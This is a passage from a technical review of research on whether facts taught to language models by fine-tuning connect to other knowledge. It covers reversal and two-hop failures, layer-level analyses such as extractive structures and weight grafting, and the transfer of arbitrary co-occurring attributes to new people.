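Lampinen and colleagues first repeated the reversal test with Berglund's celebrities. The model had to pick the person who matched a description from four names, so guessing would score 25%. With the whole training set in the prompt, it was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had been the completion of some training sentence, whatever the description, and the test names had appeared only at the start of sentences. The near-zero score therefore partly reflects a learned preference for other names, as well as a missing link between the description and the name. The same preference may explain why, in 11 of the 12 runs by Berglund and colleagues, the right name was slightly less probable than a random one.

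Their syllogism test is close to the klarbu example. Each of 69 training examples states two premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and the model must then choose among six statements about troff and yomp. After fine-tuning, the model scored somewhat above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to simple word association, because a model that has learned to link troff with glon and glon with yomp may favour "All troff are yomp" without using any logic. Association gives the wrong answer for most other forms of syllogism. The model did much better when the premises were in the prompt.

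The largest test used an invented taxonomy. The researchers built it from 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They spread the facts over 2,200 short Wikipedia-style articles, and chose wrong answers that were true of some other category so that the model couldn't guess from familiar phrases.

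On this material, the model again did better with the articles in the prompt than after fine-tuning, especially on reversals and syllogisms. But the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, unlike in the celebrity test. Facts that belong to a connected body of knowledge seem less isolated than single sentences about invented celebrities, perhaps because other sentences help the model infer the reverse. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that "eagles are a type of bird".

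The klarbu question corresponds to what Lampinen and colleagues call category holdouts. For a few categories, the training text gave only the parent category, and the test covered everything that followed from it. If the only fact given about gruds is that they are abmes, the model has to infer from facts about abmes that gruds are rony. Fine-tuned models did very poorly on this test. But putting the articles in the prompt barely helped, so the test can't show that fine-tuning is the problem. The prompt may also have sometimes lacked the necessary fact, because the researchers included only about one in eight documents from their largest data sets.

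Two further results qualify the comparison between prompts and fine-tuning. The model got worse at reversing facts in its prompt when the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names, so unfamiliar words themselves make the task harder. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning did better than prompting on some tests, including syllogisms.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy that uses the model's ability to draw inferences from its prompt to improve the training text. They prompt a model with each training sentence to generate rephrasings and reversals of it. They also prompt it with each document alongside all the others to generate inferences from the combined text. They then fine-tune on the original text and these additions. On the celebrity reversals, this raised accuracy to about the level reached with the facts in the prompt. On the taxonomy, accuracy was often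 higher than with the facts in the prompt. Accuracy improved even on reworded questions about trained facts, but the category holdouts remained difficult.

Adding inferences to the training data works well in practice, but it fits the view that fine-tuned facts stay isolated, because each inference becomes another fact for the model to memorise. Fine-tuning on "femp are more dangerous than glon" didn't reliably teach the model that glon are less dangerous than femp, so the researchers had a sentence written to state this.

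### Chains of two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) named the failure to chain facts the *two-hop curse*. They invented 693 couples and assigned a birth city to one spouse in each. One training example states that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Hay is the *bridge entity*, the link the model needs between Russ and Showing.

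For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without the intermediate step. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. With 30 paraphrases of each question, there were 68,580 training examples. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data, then asked them two-hop questions about the 243 couples.

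The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer directly, accuracy was no better than chance. The loss on the right answers, which could be measured only for the two open models, was about the same as the loss on randomly shuffled answers. This is some of the best evidence for isolation because the models had stored the facts, could combine them in writing, and had been trained on this exact type of question, which rules out several other explanations for the failure.

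One possible cause is the order of a model's layers. Text passes through them once, from first to last, so if the model stores "Russ is married to Hay" in a later layer than "Hay was born in Showing", it identifies Hay too late to look up the city. Balesni and colleagues trained the marriage facts into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplace facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy on direct answers didn't improve. They also added a loss term that rewarded the model for representing Hay internally while reading "Russ's spouse". The models learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

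Models did start to give correct direct answers when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document. But the text about Russ then also contains the city, Showing, so the model can learn to predict the city from Russ without going through Hay.

### What still fails in 2026

The two-hop failure persists in more recent experiments. In the work by Dai and colleagues discussed earlier, even full fine-tuning never exceeded 61% on chained questions, which require the model to use a learned answer as a starting point. Their models got 77% to 98% of intersection questions right, such as which protein carries both of two drugs, but recall is enough for these because the answer is the same protein the model had learned to give for each drug separately. Larger models didn't close the gap between the two question types, and adding more facts tended to widen it.

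Dai and colleagues have an explanation for why further training often doesn't help. During training, a usable representation of the new fact gradually spreads through the model's layers. But once the model recites the fact reliably, little training signal remains, so the representation can stop spreading before it reaches the layers that chain facts together.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, examined the bridge entity directly. Most of Shi's experiments change a fact about a real person, such as their country of citizenship, then ask a question that depends on it, such as who that country's head of state is. After ordinary fine-tuning, three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered about 30% of 213 such questions correctly, whereas they had answered 51% to 54% correctly on the same chains with the original facts. Adding practice questions written by another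 language model made no clear difference. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 38%, compared with 61% with the original facts.

One clue to the cause is that in 25% to 56% of the errors, the models gave the bridge itself, for example "Japan" when the question was about a head of state. Shi argues that fine-tuning stores the new country as a word to output, but the second step requires the kind of internal representation that the model forms when it reads the country's name. Balesni and colleagues had guessed at a similar explanation. To test this, Shi took the internal state that the original model has after reading "This is about Japan" and inserted it where the fine-tuned model was processing "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on one form of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%, which shows that the model could already do the second step when given the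 right input.

Shi then built this into training. Let h be the model's internal state at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e the original model's state, at the same layer, on reading "Japan". The added loss is

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

and a companion term keeps other people's countries where they were. With these terms, accuracy on the 213 questions rose to between 62% and 71%, without any two-hop questions in training.

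These are mostly altered facts about known people, so interference from the old facts may explain some of the original failure. Shi therefore also used a benchmark by Balesni and colleagues that links invented people to real things, which means there are no old facts to interfere. Ordinary fine-tuning did even worse there, at 11% and 17% for the two models tested, and the new loss raised these scores to 41% and 49%. When the question named the real thing directly, the models answered about two thirds correctly, which is a rough upper limit on these scores.

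The failure is better established than any fix for it. Dai and colleagues report that their training method, which copies information about an entity from later layers to middle ones, nearly doubled chaining accuracy in Qwen models. But in Shi's comparison, the same method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three models and badly damaged their knowledge of other facts. Both studies used open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the much larger systems that companies now sell.

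Ordinary fine-tuning also still fails at reversal. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes training on 100 randomly matched husbands and wives, with every fact stated in one direction. Accuracy in the other direction stayed at zero throughout. It rose to nearly 50% when the researchers added sentences of the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". These sentences add no information about who is married to whom, so the forward facts must have been usable in some way that ordinary training didn't bring out. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) tests whether a model can choose between a relation and its inverse in a multiple-choice prompt, but it isn't a further test of the curse because the model isn't taught any facts.

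### What the training never rewarded

The best reply to the isolation view is that several of these tests require something the training never rewarded. When a training sentence puts the name first, the loss doesn't push the model to produce the name from the description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the same point about models that predict text from left to right. On this view, the reversal curse comes from one training objective and doesn't show that models can't connect what they learn.

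Changing the training objective helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that Llama scored 0% on a reversal task, while GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved reversal. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) report breaking the curse with a new model design and no reversed text, so models may not need explicit training in the reverse direction.

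But a model that can reverse a fact may still store the two directions separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to reverse facts by being trained to fill in hidden words. The models could reverse a fact only if training had required them to predict its first entity. Inside the models, the forward and reverse directions appeared to be stored as separate entries. If this holds more widely, training a model on the missing direction makes it more useful but leaves its facts just as isolated.

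The reply also fits some failures better than others. The yes/no questions in FineTuneBench start from the person's name, as the training questions did, so direction can't explain why GPT-4o mini failed them. In the two-hop experiment, Balesni and colleagues did reward direct two-hop answers for 450 couples, and Allen-Zhu and Li gave their models thousands of practice questions about birth months. A defender of the reply could say that this practice rewarded the right answers without rewarding the method. A model can bring the loss to zero by memorising "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" as a separate fact, without recalling that the spouse is Hay. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their data may have put too little pressure on the models to learn the general method, since each bridge entity appeared in only one two-hop fact.

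Experiments on the training data support this version of the reply. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) argues that a model can fit two single facts using unrelated internal features for the entity they share (the bridge entity), which leaves the facts unconnected. In small synthetic settings, adding an example that maps each bridge entity to itself was enough for models to answer two-hop questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models chained facts reliably when the second fact was of a kind that had served as a second step in training, and always failed otherwise. In the failures, the lower layers found the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to output such facts instead of reasoning with them.

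Ordinary text uses a pretraining fact in many different ways, so the model has probably had much more of this kind of practice with it than with an invented fact. That may be why, in tests by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of two-hop questions directly when only the first fact was new, but failed completely when both facts were invented.

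## The case that new facts connect to what pretraining taught

Models chain facts better when only one of them is new. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python. When asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language, the model can often answer correctly, although no training text connects Kevin with Python's creator. During pretraining, it learned who created Python and how to recall facts about a language from its name.

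On this view, a model can use a fact about a new person if pretraining gave it mechanisms for processing facts of that kind and fine-tuning stores the fact where those mechanisms can access it. Feng and colleagues, who give the fullest statement of the view, tested it mainly on OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

### Finding the parts that store and use a fact

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Feng and colleagues call a single head or MLP, at one layer and one token of the prompt, a component. They propose that three groups of components work together when a model trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" completes "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese":

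- Upstream components process the prompt and form an internal representation of John Doe.
- Informative components hold the new link from John Doe to Tokyo, which fine-tuning wrote into their weights.
- Downstream components take the resulting representation of Tokyo and turn it into the language.

Pretraining supplies the upstream and downstream components. Feng and colleagues call them *extractive structures*, because they extract the stored fact.

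The researchers compare the model before and after fine-tuning to find out which components do which job. Let R be the log-probability that the original model gives to the first token of the right answer, "Japanese". R[A ← B] is the same log-probability after replacing A with B, and a prime marks anything taken from the fine-tuned model.

If component C stores the new fact, then giving the original model C's fine-tuned weights, and changing nothing else, should make the right answer more likely:

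informative score = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

A downstream component should help only when the new information reaches it. In this test C keeps its original weights, but its input z′_C comes from earlier layers that have been through fine-tuning. The rest of the model then runs on C's new output:

downstream score = R[output of C ← f_C(z′_C, W_C)] − R

Here f_C is the computation that C performs.

Upstream components are harder to detect, because their own weights hardly matter to what the model has learned. The test is whether later layers depend on them more than before. The researchers measure how far R falls when they replace C's output with a constant, its average over the data set. They do this once with the original weights in the later layers and once with the fine-tuned weights there:

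upstream score = fall in R with later layers fine-tuned − fall in R with later layers original

As an invented example, suppose that silencing C lowers R by 0.1 when the later layers are original and by 1.5 when they are fine-tuned. The score is the difference, 1.4, so C matters mostly because fine-tuning stored something in the later layers for it to look up.

Running each intervention for every component would take far too long, so Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients. The informative score, for example, is roughly the gradient of R with respect to C's weights multiplied by the change in those weights. The estimates are accurate only for small changes, so they are more useful for deciding which components to examine than as proof.

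### A new fact as the first step or the second

Feng and colleagues built two small data sets, each pairing 20 names at random with 20 large cities. The new fact is the first step of a two-step chain in one data set and the second step in the other.

| New fact is | Fine-tuning text | Test prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first step | John Doe lives in Tokyo | The people in the city John Doe is from speak | Japanese |
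| the second step | The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe | The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple is | John Doe |

The data uses ordinary names, such as Grace Miller and Ethan Parker, and the pretraining text surely mentions people who share them. But the cities paired with these names are random, and before fine-tuning the model ranked the right answers no better than chance. Grace Miller is in effect a new entity that is only partly described. The fine-tuning data includes her city but not the language spoken there, and nobody in the experiment is wholly unseen.

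After eight passes over the facts, the mean rank of the right answer was 0.00 on the language questions and 1.80 on the mayor questions. On the language questions, the scores located the new fact mainly in the early and middle MLPs at the tokens of the person's name, while late MLPs and attention heads at the last token were downstream. The model seems to recall John Doe's city first and then look up the language. On the mayor questions, the scores located the new fact in the late layers at the last token, while early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name were upstream.

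Fine-tuning cannot tell whether a fact will later serve as the first step of a chain or the second. If the map is right, then storing a fact only in the late layers should ruin the language questions, and storing it only in the earlier ones should ruin the mayor questions. Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing either the first 24 of OLMo's 32 layers or the last 8 during fine-tuning. The figures are mean ranks among 20 options:

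| Frozen layers | Where people live | Language questions | Who is mayor | Mayor questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Every model that received any training recalled the facts perfectly, so a developer who checked only recall couldn't distinguish a model that can use the fact about John Doe's city from one that mostly can't.

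The table also counts against a simpler explanation of the success on language questions, that learning to output "Tokyo" makes every word associated with Tokyo more likely. With the first 24 layers frozen, the model learned to output "Tokyo" just as well, but it ranked "Japanese" only somewhat better than an untrained model would.

Freezing the early layers improved the mean rank on the mayor questions from 1.80 to 0.50, presumably because training then had to store the whole fact in the late layers, where it is needed for those questions. Without freezing, fine-tuning seems to store facts mainly in the earlier layers. When Feng and colleagues trained all the layers and then reset the first 24 to their original weights, the mean rank on questions about where people live rose to 5.10. Resetting the last 8 instead left it at 0.00.

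Shi's tests of altered facts support the same division between layers. AlphaEdit, one of the methods Shi compared, writes a fact directly into the early MLPs that process the subject's name. Three open models edited this way answered 46% to 53% of chained questions when the new fact was the first step, compared with about 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. They answered only 2% to 12% when the new fact was the second step. Feng and colleagues conclude that edits should write a fact into every layer.

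The mayor test is a better test than Shi's of whether a new fact works as a second step, because OLMo had to choose among 20 newly trained names. One of Shi's results seems to show the opposite. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 81% to 89% of the questions in which the new fact came last, far more than when it came first. But Shi trained a separate adapter for each fact, so a model could score well by giving its one trained answer to every similar question. Ordinary fine-tuning did have this effect on other subjects of the same relation, where the models kept only 26% to 42% of their correct answers.

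Models may also fail to chain two new facts partly because the facts are stored in the wrong layers. When Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal state for an entity from one layer to another, the best choice of layers raised accuracy on chained questions by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, went from 12% to 50% on biomedical facts. The researchers used the right answers to help choose those layers, so 50% is an upper limit on what better placement could achieve.

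### Where the machinery comes from

Pretraining text isn't written to teach a model how to use its own weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that the machinery for this develops when a model trains on an implication of a fact it has already learned. Suppose a model has learned that a singer lives in Toronto, and then trains on a sentence about the singer's city in which the next word is "English". Training can lower the loss by memorising that sentence, or by improving the model's ability to retrieve the stored city and derive the language from it. The second kind of update is fitted to how the model stores facts, so it should also help with facts learned later.

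If this is right, the order of the training data matters, because a model trained on an implication before the fact behind it has no stored fact to retrieve and can only memorise the implication.

Feng and colleagues tested the prediction with two invented relations, "dax" and "wug". They assigned a random animal to each of 20 cities. Tokyo's animal was the tiger, for example, so if John Doe dax Tokyo, then John Doe wug the tiger. The training text never pairs a city with its animal, so the model can learn the pairing only from people who appear in both kinds of sentence.

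Feng and colleagues trained three copies of OLMo on dax and wug sentences about 80 names. One copy was trained on all the dax facts first, another on all the wug implications first, and the third on a mix of the two. Each copy was trained on every sentence eight times. The researchers then fine-tuned all three copies on dax facts about 20 new names and tested whether the models could supply the matching animals.

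All three copies had learned their training sentences, and they had seen the same sentences equally often. But the copy that saw implications first did much worse on the new names than the other two. Feng and colleagues argue that what a model learns from a sentence depends on what its weights already contain. This differs from the common view that machine learning chooses, from a large family of functions, one that fits the data, in which case order should make no difference. Ordinary pretraining text is shuffled, so many implications will come after their facts by chance, as in the mixed condition.

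The prediction did not hold completely, because the copy that saw implications first still improved a little on the new names. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2, some training settings gave similar results for both orders. Another mechanism must therefore exist, but they do not identify it. One possibility is that when a model already links John Doe to the tiger and then learns his city, the training also links the tiger to the city.

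This experiment tests transfer to other entities of the same kind, because training on 80 people changed the answers about 20 others. It also needed only about four people per city, and Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why so few examples can be enough. But the 20 new people are again partly described new entities, like Mara Venn in the example of the coloured cards. The fine-tuning data include their cities but not their animals. Without a dax sentence for a name, a learner would have no basis for choosing one animal over another and could not expect to beat 1 in 20. For a held-out known entity, the city would have to come from pretraining. Mehri and Schütze tie success on such entities to linear readability, meaning how accurately a simple linear classifier can read the needed value from the model's representation of the entity.

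### Moving the machinery to another model

When dax facts come first, the model should learn the facts in the first half of training and the machinery in the second. The change in the weights during the second half should then contain the machinery, and adding that change to a model with different facts should make the model apply it to those facts. Feng and colleagues call this weight grafting:

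1. Train the original model, with weights W, on the dax facts F. This gives W_F.
2. Continue training on the matching wug implications. This gives W_F,Impl.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on a different set of dax facts, F′, which assigns new random cities to the same 80 names. This gives W_F′.
4. Add the change from step 2 to the weights from step 3:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

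Suppose John Doe dax Tokyo in F and Paris in F′, and that Tokyo is paired with the tiger and Paris with the zebra. If the weight change contains only memorised answers, the grafted model will link John Doe to the tiger. If it contains a way to get from a stored city to its animal, the model will link him to the zebra, even though training never connected the two.

A control is necessary because training on any wug sentences might help, whether or not the model knew the facts behind them. For the control, the researchers trained the original model on the wug sentences alone and grafted that change instead:

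W_control = W_F′ + (W_Impl − W)

These are the mean ranks for OLMo:

| Model | Animals implied by F′ (zebra) | Animals implied by F (tiger) | Dax facts in F′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_F′, no graft | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| W_graft | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| W_control | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The control model mostly reproduced the memorised animals. The grafted model favoured animals that its own facts implied, even though it had never trained on those combinations. This is strong evidence that OLMo learned a procedure it could apply to other facts. The graft also carried some memorised answers, since the animals implied by F improved from 8.55 to 3.30.

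The graft's results for new and memorised animals depend on the training settings. Over five runs at the same learning rate and number of passes, the new animals averaged a rank of 1.7 and the memorised ones 3.4. At a third of that learning rate, the new animals averaged 5.2 and the memorised ones 1.3. Grafts in the three other models never did as well as in OLMo. Their best average ranks for the new animals were 3.7 in Llama 3, 4.6 in Qwen 2 and 5.2 in Gemma 2, and in each case the grafted model ranked the memorised animals higher. The evidence for a reusable procedure is therefore clear in OLMo and much weaker in the other models.

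Feng and colleagues also checked whether the graft acts through the downstream components, as their account requires. They scored each component on how much the graft relied on changes to its weights and on its downstream role when the model later learned new facts. The two scores were correlated more than chance would predict, but only weakly (r² = 0.10 for MLPs and 0.07 for attention heads).

### Using a fact at the name or at the last word

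The freezing experiments show which layers need to hold a new fact. Nief, Reber and colleagues (*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, 2025) tested at which words of a prompt the model needs its fine-tuned weights. They used short articles and question-answer pairs to teach four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters about 1,000 invented films. They then prompted the models with sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with".

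A common way to locate such knowledge, activation patching, copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. But the copied state overwrites everything that earlier layers had computed. The experimenter can't tell whether a component retrieved the co-star's name or only passed it along. Nief and colleagues leave the incoming state alone and swap the weights that process it, choosing afresh at every token:

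weights of component c at token t = fine-tuned if γ_c(t) = 1, pretrained if γ_c(t) = 0

The experimenter sets each γ to 0 or 1. For example, if γ is 1 only at the tokens of "Brad Pitt", the fine-tuned model processes his name and the pretrained model processes the rest of the sentence.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name and the last token nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. In some models and prompts, one of the two places was enough.

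When the fine-tuned weights process only the name, the model adds information about the co-star to its representation of Brad Pitt, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment. The pretrained weights can sometimes turn that information into an answer. This directly supports the view that new facts connect to what pretraining taught, because those weights were never trained on the new fact. When the fine-tuned weights process only the last token, the name keeps its pretrained representation, and late layers supply the missing fact just before the answer. The researchers call this recall, using the word more narrowly than for the ability to repeat a trained fact. GPT-2 XL seemed to rely more on enrichment, while the newer Gemma and Llama models had stronger last-token recall.

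Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to study what the last token contributes. They trained one model on sentences that always put one actor first, and another on both orders. The one-way model had learned how such sentences work but couldn't name the first actor when given the second. Replacing some of its weights at the last token with the other model's largely fixed this. The fix required weights from both the feedforward networks (MLPs) and the output projection, which writes attention's result back into the model's running state. Leaving out the output projection lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Feng and colleagues had also found that late attention heads store part of a new fact, whereas most earlier work had concluded that MLPs store facts and attention heads move information around.

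The results were similar whether the actors were real or invented, and when the training text reassigned real actors to real films. Whether the model already knows the person seems to make little difference to how it stores and repeats a single fact. With 20 real Wikipedia articles about films released after Gemma, the same two places mattered most, though using either one alone worked less well than it had with the invented films.

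Nief and colleagues tested only direct questions about trained facts, and counted an answer as right if its first token was among the model's top five. They didn't test whether enrichment or last-token recall supports implications, but the freezing results suggest that each supports a different kind. To answer a question about the language in John Doe's city, the model has to retrieve the city early, at his name, so that later layers can use it to retrieve the language. Enrichment provides the city that early. A fact that becomes available only at the last token is too late to be the first step in such a chain, though it can still be the final step.

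### How far the connection reaches

Feng and colleagues' results are very sensitive to the learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update. OLMo learned the facts at both 0.000003 and 0.00001, but it ranked their implications much worse at the higher rate. The researchers therefore concentrated on the rates at which implications emerged most reliably. Someone who fine-tuned the same model on the same sentences at the higher rate might conclude that new facts stay isolated, and couldn't detect the problem by testing recall, which would still be perfect. Llama, Gemma and Qwen needed different rates, and they also did worse on the mayor questions than on the language questions.

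Mean rank is also a lenient measure, since it only compares the right answer with the other options in a set of 20. A model can rank the right answer first and still write something else when a user asks the question. Shi's experiment with invented people and real things, in which ordinary fine-tuning did so poorly, required the models to write out the answer. The models and kinds of fact differed too, so scoring may explain only part of the gap between that result and OLMo's mean rank of 0.00.

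The 20 cities are famous, and pretraining text connects each one with its language many times. All the answers are short, and each begins with a different token. Balesni and colleagues call the set-up well controlled but advise caution because it covers only one type of entity. The result could be very different if the new fact linked to an obscure village or the question needed a sentence-long answer.

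Models can't always combine even the facts they already know. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with step-by-step reasoning switched off chained two facts from memory in only 37% to 64% of questions, although they knew every fact involved. With the facts in the prompt under invented names, they got at least 94% right on chains of up to three steps. A model that could use a new fact exactly as it uses old ones would therefore still fail many chained questions.

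Pretraining itself may sometimes store facts in places where later steps can't use them. Shi chose chains of two facts that Qwen2.5 already knew and retrained the model on the first fact in each. The training included the loss term that makes the stored entity resemble one the model has just read. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, though the training contained no new information. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text gave 57%.

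The strongest evidence against a general procedure comes from Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They extended the bioS biographies by giving each of 100,000 invented people a closest friend and an enemy, then trained small models from scratch. The training text included an ordinary biography of every person and, for one group, two-step statements such as when a person's closest friend was born. The models were then trained on questions about three quarters of that group. The best model built on the GPT-2 design correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about the remaining quarter. For people who had only biographies, it correctly answered 1% of two-step questions, even though it correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions about them.

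The wording of the two-step statements also mattered. Accuracy reached 54% in plain English when the statements left the friend unnamed, but stayed at 2% when they named the friend. When the name is in the sentence, the model can predict the birth date without recalling who the friend is, so training doesn't reward that step.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that models learn associations tied to particular people, not reusable logic for combining facts. The procedure did work for new names in the dax experiment, but the two tests differed in what was new. The dax experiment linked new people to the same 20 cities, and the model had already practised getting from those cities to their animals. In the biographies, friends always came from the same group, so a person without two-step statements had a friend without them too, and that friend's birth date had never been the second step for anyone.

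This fits the finding in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that a model can chain two facts only when the second is of a kind that appeared as a second step in training. This limit seems to arise because a single-fact question names its entity in the prompt, so the lower layers can look up the answer and the upper layers only have to output it. In a chain, the upper layers receive the second fact's entity as an internal state and have to look up the answer themselves.

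Some extra training of the upper layers substantially improved accuracy on the chains that had failed. This training used the same single facts but supplied the entity and relation as internal states instead of words. The explanation fits OLMo's improvement on the mayor questions when its early layers were frozen, since the late layers then had to learn the new fact themselves. For someone adding facts to a model, a new employee who works in a well-known city is therefore an easier case than a new office whose own attributes the model has only just learned.

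## The case that transfer follows co-occurrence, true or not

In the dax experiment, OLMo learned to pair Tokyo with the tiger and applied the pairing to people who appeared only in dax sentences. That pairing does not hold outside the training text. A model that applies an invented rule to new people so easily may also apply an accidental or false one. Huang and colleagues argue that it does, and that right and wrong inferences about new people come from a single mechanism.

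Suppose a model trains on three sentences: Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris. It may then answer that Raul speaks French, which is probably right. If the second sentence is instead "Alice codes in Java", the model may answer that Raul codes in Java, although living in Paris is no good reason to think so. On this account, fine-tuning links any two attributes that the same people share in the training text, even if the two never appear in the same sentence.

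### True pairs and arbitrary ones

Huang and colleagues divided 100 invented names into five groups of 20 and assigned each group one fact and one implication, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The fine-tuning text stated the fact for all 20 people in a group but the implication for only four. They then tested the model on the implication for the other 16, who are partly described new entities, like Mara Venn in the coloured-card example.

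The researchers ran the experiment with five kinds of pair. One matched cities with the languages people speak there. Another used the same cities and languages but gave every city a wrong language, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin and those in Berlin spoke French. The other three joined unrelated things: country of birth with programming language, profession with a disliked colour, and sport with a style of music. For example, one invented man, Daniel Gray, was born in Brazil and codes in Assembly.

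These are the mean ranks of the right implication among ten candidates, averaged over three runs:

| Model | City, true language | City, wrong language | Country, code | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
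| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Guessing among all 10 candidates would give 4.5, and knowing only the type of answer would give 2. Of the 20 results for false or arbitrary pairs, 17 are below 2 and 10 are below 1. Four examples per group were often enough for a model to extend a meaningless pattern to 16 other people.

The models did not learn all the patterns equally well. Gemma and OLMo scored only slightly better than 2 on professions and colours, though both did well on countries and programming languages. Qwen failed on two kinds of pair. There are only four other languages, so its score of 4.55 for wrong languages means it sometimes ranked cities above the right answer. That score also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 2.33.

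Wrong languages are a harder test than the other arbitrary pairs because fine-tuning has to override associations the model learned in pretraining. A model that still ranked French first for people in Paris could rank Mandarin no higher than second, and if it ordered the other languages at random, its mean rank would be 2.5. Gemma's mean rank was 0.19, so four examples per city usually outweighed the pretraining data about the languages of Paris and Tokyo.

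The researchers tried six learning rates for each model and kind of pair, and reported results for the one with the lowest mean rank on the test questions, so the settings were favourable to transfer. Other rates might well give less false transfer, just as some gave less true transfer in Feng and colleagues' tests.

They also ran the test with the names of 500 real people from PopQA, a large set of factual questions. They paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random, stated the sport for half the people, and tested the models on the other half. Mean ranks ran from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen. Ranking the sports first among the 20 candidates, but in random order, would give a mean rank of 4.5, so the pattern carried over here too. Llama's 2.29 is weak evidence, because its standard error was 4.26.

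### When following a pattern is a mistake

Huang and colleagues call the transfer of arbitrary pairs hallucination, but nothing in the training text distinguishes these pairs from the true ones. In Daniel Gray's group, everyone whose programming language appears in the text uses Assembly, and the researchers assigned Assembly to the other 16 as well. The test counts "Assembly" as the right answer for them, so a model that infers the language from the rest of the group can score up to 100%. The same inference gives the right colour for Mara Venn's card.

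The answer about Assembly looks unfounded only to someone with outside knowledge. A person who read the same 120 statements might notice the pattern, but would doubt that country of birth determines which programming language someone uses. The models were also trained on a great deal of text about programmers, yet they still followed the pattern.

Mean rank doesn't measure how much probability a model gives its top answer. A model that gives Assembly a probability of 12% and each of the other nine candidates slightly less has a perfect rank of 0, just like one that gives Assembly 99%. The experiment therefore shows only that arbitrary patterns change which answer a model ranks first.

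### Why training fills in the missing fact

To explain why so few examples are enough, Huang and colleagues analysed a far simpler model. It has one attention layer with a single head, and no MLP. Each prompt consists of a person, a relation and a marker that ends the sequence. If the model always pays equal attention to the person and the relation, the score of an answer is the sum of two entries in one matrix, W:

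score(answer) = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation)

When the question is about Mara Venn's card, the score of "green" is the sum of a number tied to her name and a number tied to the question, which is the same for everybody. Only the entries for her name can favour green over red, and no training sentence gives the colour of her card. The model's answer depends on the values that training leaves in those entries.

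In a real transformer, W is the product of an output matrix and a value matrix, W = W_O W_Vᵀ. Theorists often merge the two into a single matrix to simplify their proofs. With a large enough inner dimension, the merged and separate versions can compute the same functions, but Huang and colleagues prove that training can lead them to different answers.

Many matrices fit the training sentences perfectly, so the question is which of them gradient descent finds. Define the margin as

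margin = score of the right answer − score of a wrong answer

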